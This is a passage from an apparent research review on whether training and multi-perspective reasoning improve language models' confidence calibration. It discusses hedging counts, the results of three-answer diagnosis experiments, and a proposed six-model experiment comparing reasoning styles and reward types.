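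The researchers also counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "I don't know" in traces for AIME 2025. RLCM's responses contained fewer of these phrases than responses from the starting model or the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Relative to length, RLCM hedged about as often as the starting model. Calibration had improved overall without an increase in hedging, so a study that used hedges to measure humility would have missed the improvement or reported a decline. However, users don't see the probe's output, and the study doesn't show that RLCM's remaining hedges were more informative.

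The right-or-wrong reward sharply reduced self-correction phrases, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", relative to the length of the output. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewarding accuracy makes models more conversational. The difference may be because Kim and colleagues trained base models that had yet to develop the habit of self-correction, while Wang, Zuo and colleagues started with a model that had already learned it from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Further training on accuracy may therefore remove some of the self-correction that earlier training introduced.

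### One answer or several

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether reasoning over alternatives improves calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B to give either one answer or three different answers, with and without a scoring rule for confidence. When prompting for three answers, they also told the model to consider separately why each could be right or wrong.

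The table shows the results for medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms and risk factors, where several diagnoses can count as correct. Coverage measures how many correct diagnoses a set of three contains. The researchers sampled the one-answer models three times to make comparable sets. The paper describes coverage both as a number and as a share, so the models' relative scores are easier to interpret than the absolute values.

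| Model gives | Reward | Coverage | Top-answer accuracy | Top-answer ECE | Top-answer Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Correctness only | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| One answer | Correctness and scoring rule | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Three answers | Correctness only | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Three answers | Correctness and scoring rule | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

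With the scoring rule, giving three answers raised coverage from 0.65 to 0.77 but lowered top-answer accuracy from 0.55 to 0.43. The reward may explain the drop in accuracy, because it counts correct answers in any order. A model gets the same reward for putting the best diagnosis third as for putting it first, but the evaluation treats the first as its top answer. Producing three answers in one response took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses.

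Calibration can mean three different things here. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model assigns a probability of 45% to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis.

- **Top-answer calibration** concerns only the 45%. First answers with that confidence should be right 45% of the time.
- **Per-answer calibration** pools all the diagnoses and compares each confidence with how often such diagnoses are right.
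- **Set-level calibration** concerns the chance that at least one diagnosis is right, which the researchers calculate as 1 − (0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80), or 71%. The formula treats the diagnoses as independent, which is doubtful when they explain the same symptoms.

In this case, the reference list included pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the set succeeded but the top answer failed. For models giving three answers, the scoring rule reduced set-level ECE from 0.13 to 0.02 and per-answer ECE from 0.10 to 0.04. Puri and colleagues warn against comparing these two measures with those for one-answer models, because repeated samples often contain duplicates. Only the top-answer figures can be compared directly.

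In that comparison, most of the improvement in calibration came from the scoring rule, which almost eliminated the top-answer ECE whether the model gave one answer or three. Asking for three answers without a scoring rule reduced ECE from 0.34 to 0.16, much less than scoring a single answer did.

Puri and colleagues do not report AUROC, but the Brier scores suggest that discrimination was poor. A model that is right 55% of the time would score 0.2475 by stating 55% confidence in every case, and one that is right 43% of the time would score 0.245 by stating 43%. The two models with Brier scores both got 0.24. Their stated confidence was therefore hardly more useful than a constant, and reasoning over three diagnoses doesn't seem to have changed that.

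Results on the other two tasks were more mixed. For one, the researchers removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from trivia questions. With the scoring rule, top-answer ECE was 0.13 for the one-answer model and 0.31 for the three-answer model, which tended to make its confidences add up to 100% even though the correct answer was among its three less than 30% of the time. Normalising confidences over a list has the same weakness when the list omits the correct answer.

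However, the three-answer model may have had better discrimination on the trivia questions. If we assume that both models were overconfident throughout, subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its stated confidences lowers its Brier score by the square of its ECE. The one-answer model's score falls from 0.16 to about 0.14, no better than if it had always stated its average success rate. The three-answer model's score falls from 0.22 to about 0.12, whereas always stating its average success rate would score 0.15. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it is the best hint in the study that considering alternatives helped the model recognise its mistakes.

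The third task was writing short programs. With the scoring rule, giving three answers instead of one raised top-answer accuracy from 0.27 to 0.48 and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the Brier score was still 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% confidence every time.

### Listing answers and relating them

Multi-perspective reasoning involves relating rival answers as well as listing them. In terms of integrative complexity, listing three plausible diagnoses shows differentiation, while integration requires explaining how they relate. A doctor might reason that fever fits both pneumonia and tuberculosis, so it does little to distinguish them, while a sudden onset favours pneumonia and low body weight favours tuberculosis. She would then know how much each clue should change her confidence, and that a test ruling out one disease makes the other more likely.

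Puri and colleagues' reward scores the diagnoses and their probabilities but not the reasoning that connects them. Some of their model's traces compare and rank diagnoses. But a model could also list three familiar diseases with typical probabilities, and it could be well calibrated without weighing any evidence.

Different perspectives can also support the same answer. An economist and an engineer might agree that a lower speed limit saves lives but give different reasons, and because those reasons are independent, the agreement could justify more confidence. Conversely, three different answers can all come from one mistaken assumption. Requiring distinct answers would miss the agreement in the first case and make the reasoning in the second look broader than it is.

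The reward also affects how varied a model's answers are. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that when a model gave several answers under one fixed reward, the answers' strengths stopped growing more different early in training. Their method splits the reward into parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass, and scores each set of answers by its best answer under many random weightings of those parts. A set then earns more if its answers have different strengths. Training with this method made later searches through the answers more successful, but the method was designed to find good solutions rather than to estimate confidence.

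### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model to integrate perspectives and then measures calibration on new questions. Kim et al. and Wang, Fan et al. measured accuracy. The studies of RLCR, CALIBER and RLCM did not vary how many perspectives the model considered. Puri et al. varied the number of answers, but this also changed what the model had to produce.

A direct test would vary the reasoning and the reward separately, while every model gives one final answer and one confidence. This would take six copies of the same starting model:

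| Reasoning taught before reinforcement learning | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with a Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One line of argument | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| A list of rival answers, each considered separately | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
| Rival views, with an explanation of how they relate | Copy 5 | Copy 6 |

Researchers would teach each style with the same number of example traces, matched for length and how often they reach the right answer. All six copies would then train with reinforcement learning on the same factual questions. Each copy would need several training runs, because results can vary between runs. Trained coders should score a sample of the final traces for dialectical complexity, since a model may abandon the style it learned or reduce it to a formula.

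The test questions should come from subjects outside the training set and include forecasts that resolve after training ends. Besides accuracy and ECE, the researchers would need three results:

1. The Brier score after recalibrating every copy on a separate set of questions. Recalibration removes any advantage from being more cautious in general.
2. AUROC among repeated answers to the same question, using questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This removes the effect of question difficulty.
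3. The change in confidence when an editor replaces the strongest rival view in a trace with an irrelevant one, as in the test of preference training proposed earlier.

The test set must be large. If two models each have an AUROC of about 0.75 and 70% accuracy, the difference in AUROC between them would be uncertain by about ±0.04 with 1,000 questions and ±0.02 with about 5,000.

Comparing copies 2, 4 and 6 would show whether multi-perspective reasoning helps when training already scores confidence. If copy 6 has better discrimination than copy 2 but copy 4 does not, relating the views matters more than listing them. Comparing copies 1, 3 and 5 would show whether the reasoning helps without that scoring. It might not, because a model can generate a strong objection and still state 100% confidence if nothing in training discourages it.

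A much cheaper study could come first. Damani and colleagues have released their RLCR models, and Kim and colleagues have a method for labelling perspective shifts and reconciliation in traces. Researchers could use that method to label traces from models trained with and without the Brier penalty. If weighing rival views helps a model judge its own answers, the penalty should make such weighing more common, and the weighing should lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right answers to the same question.
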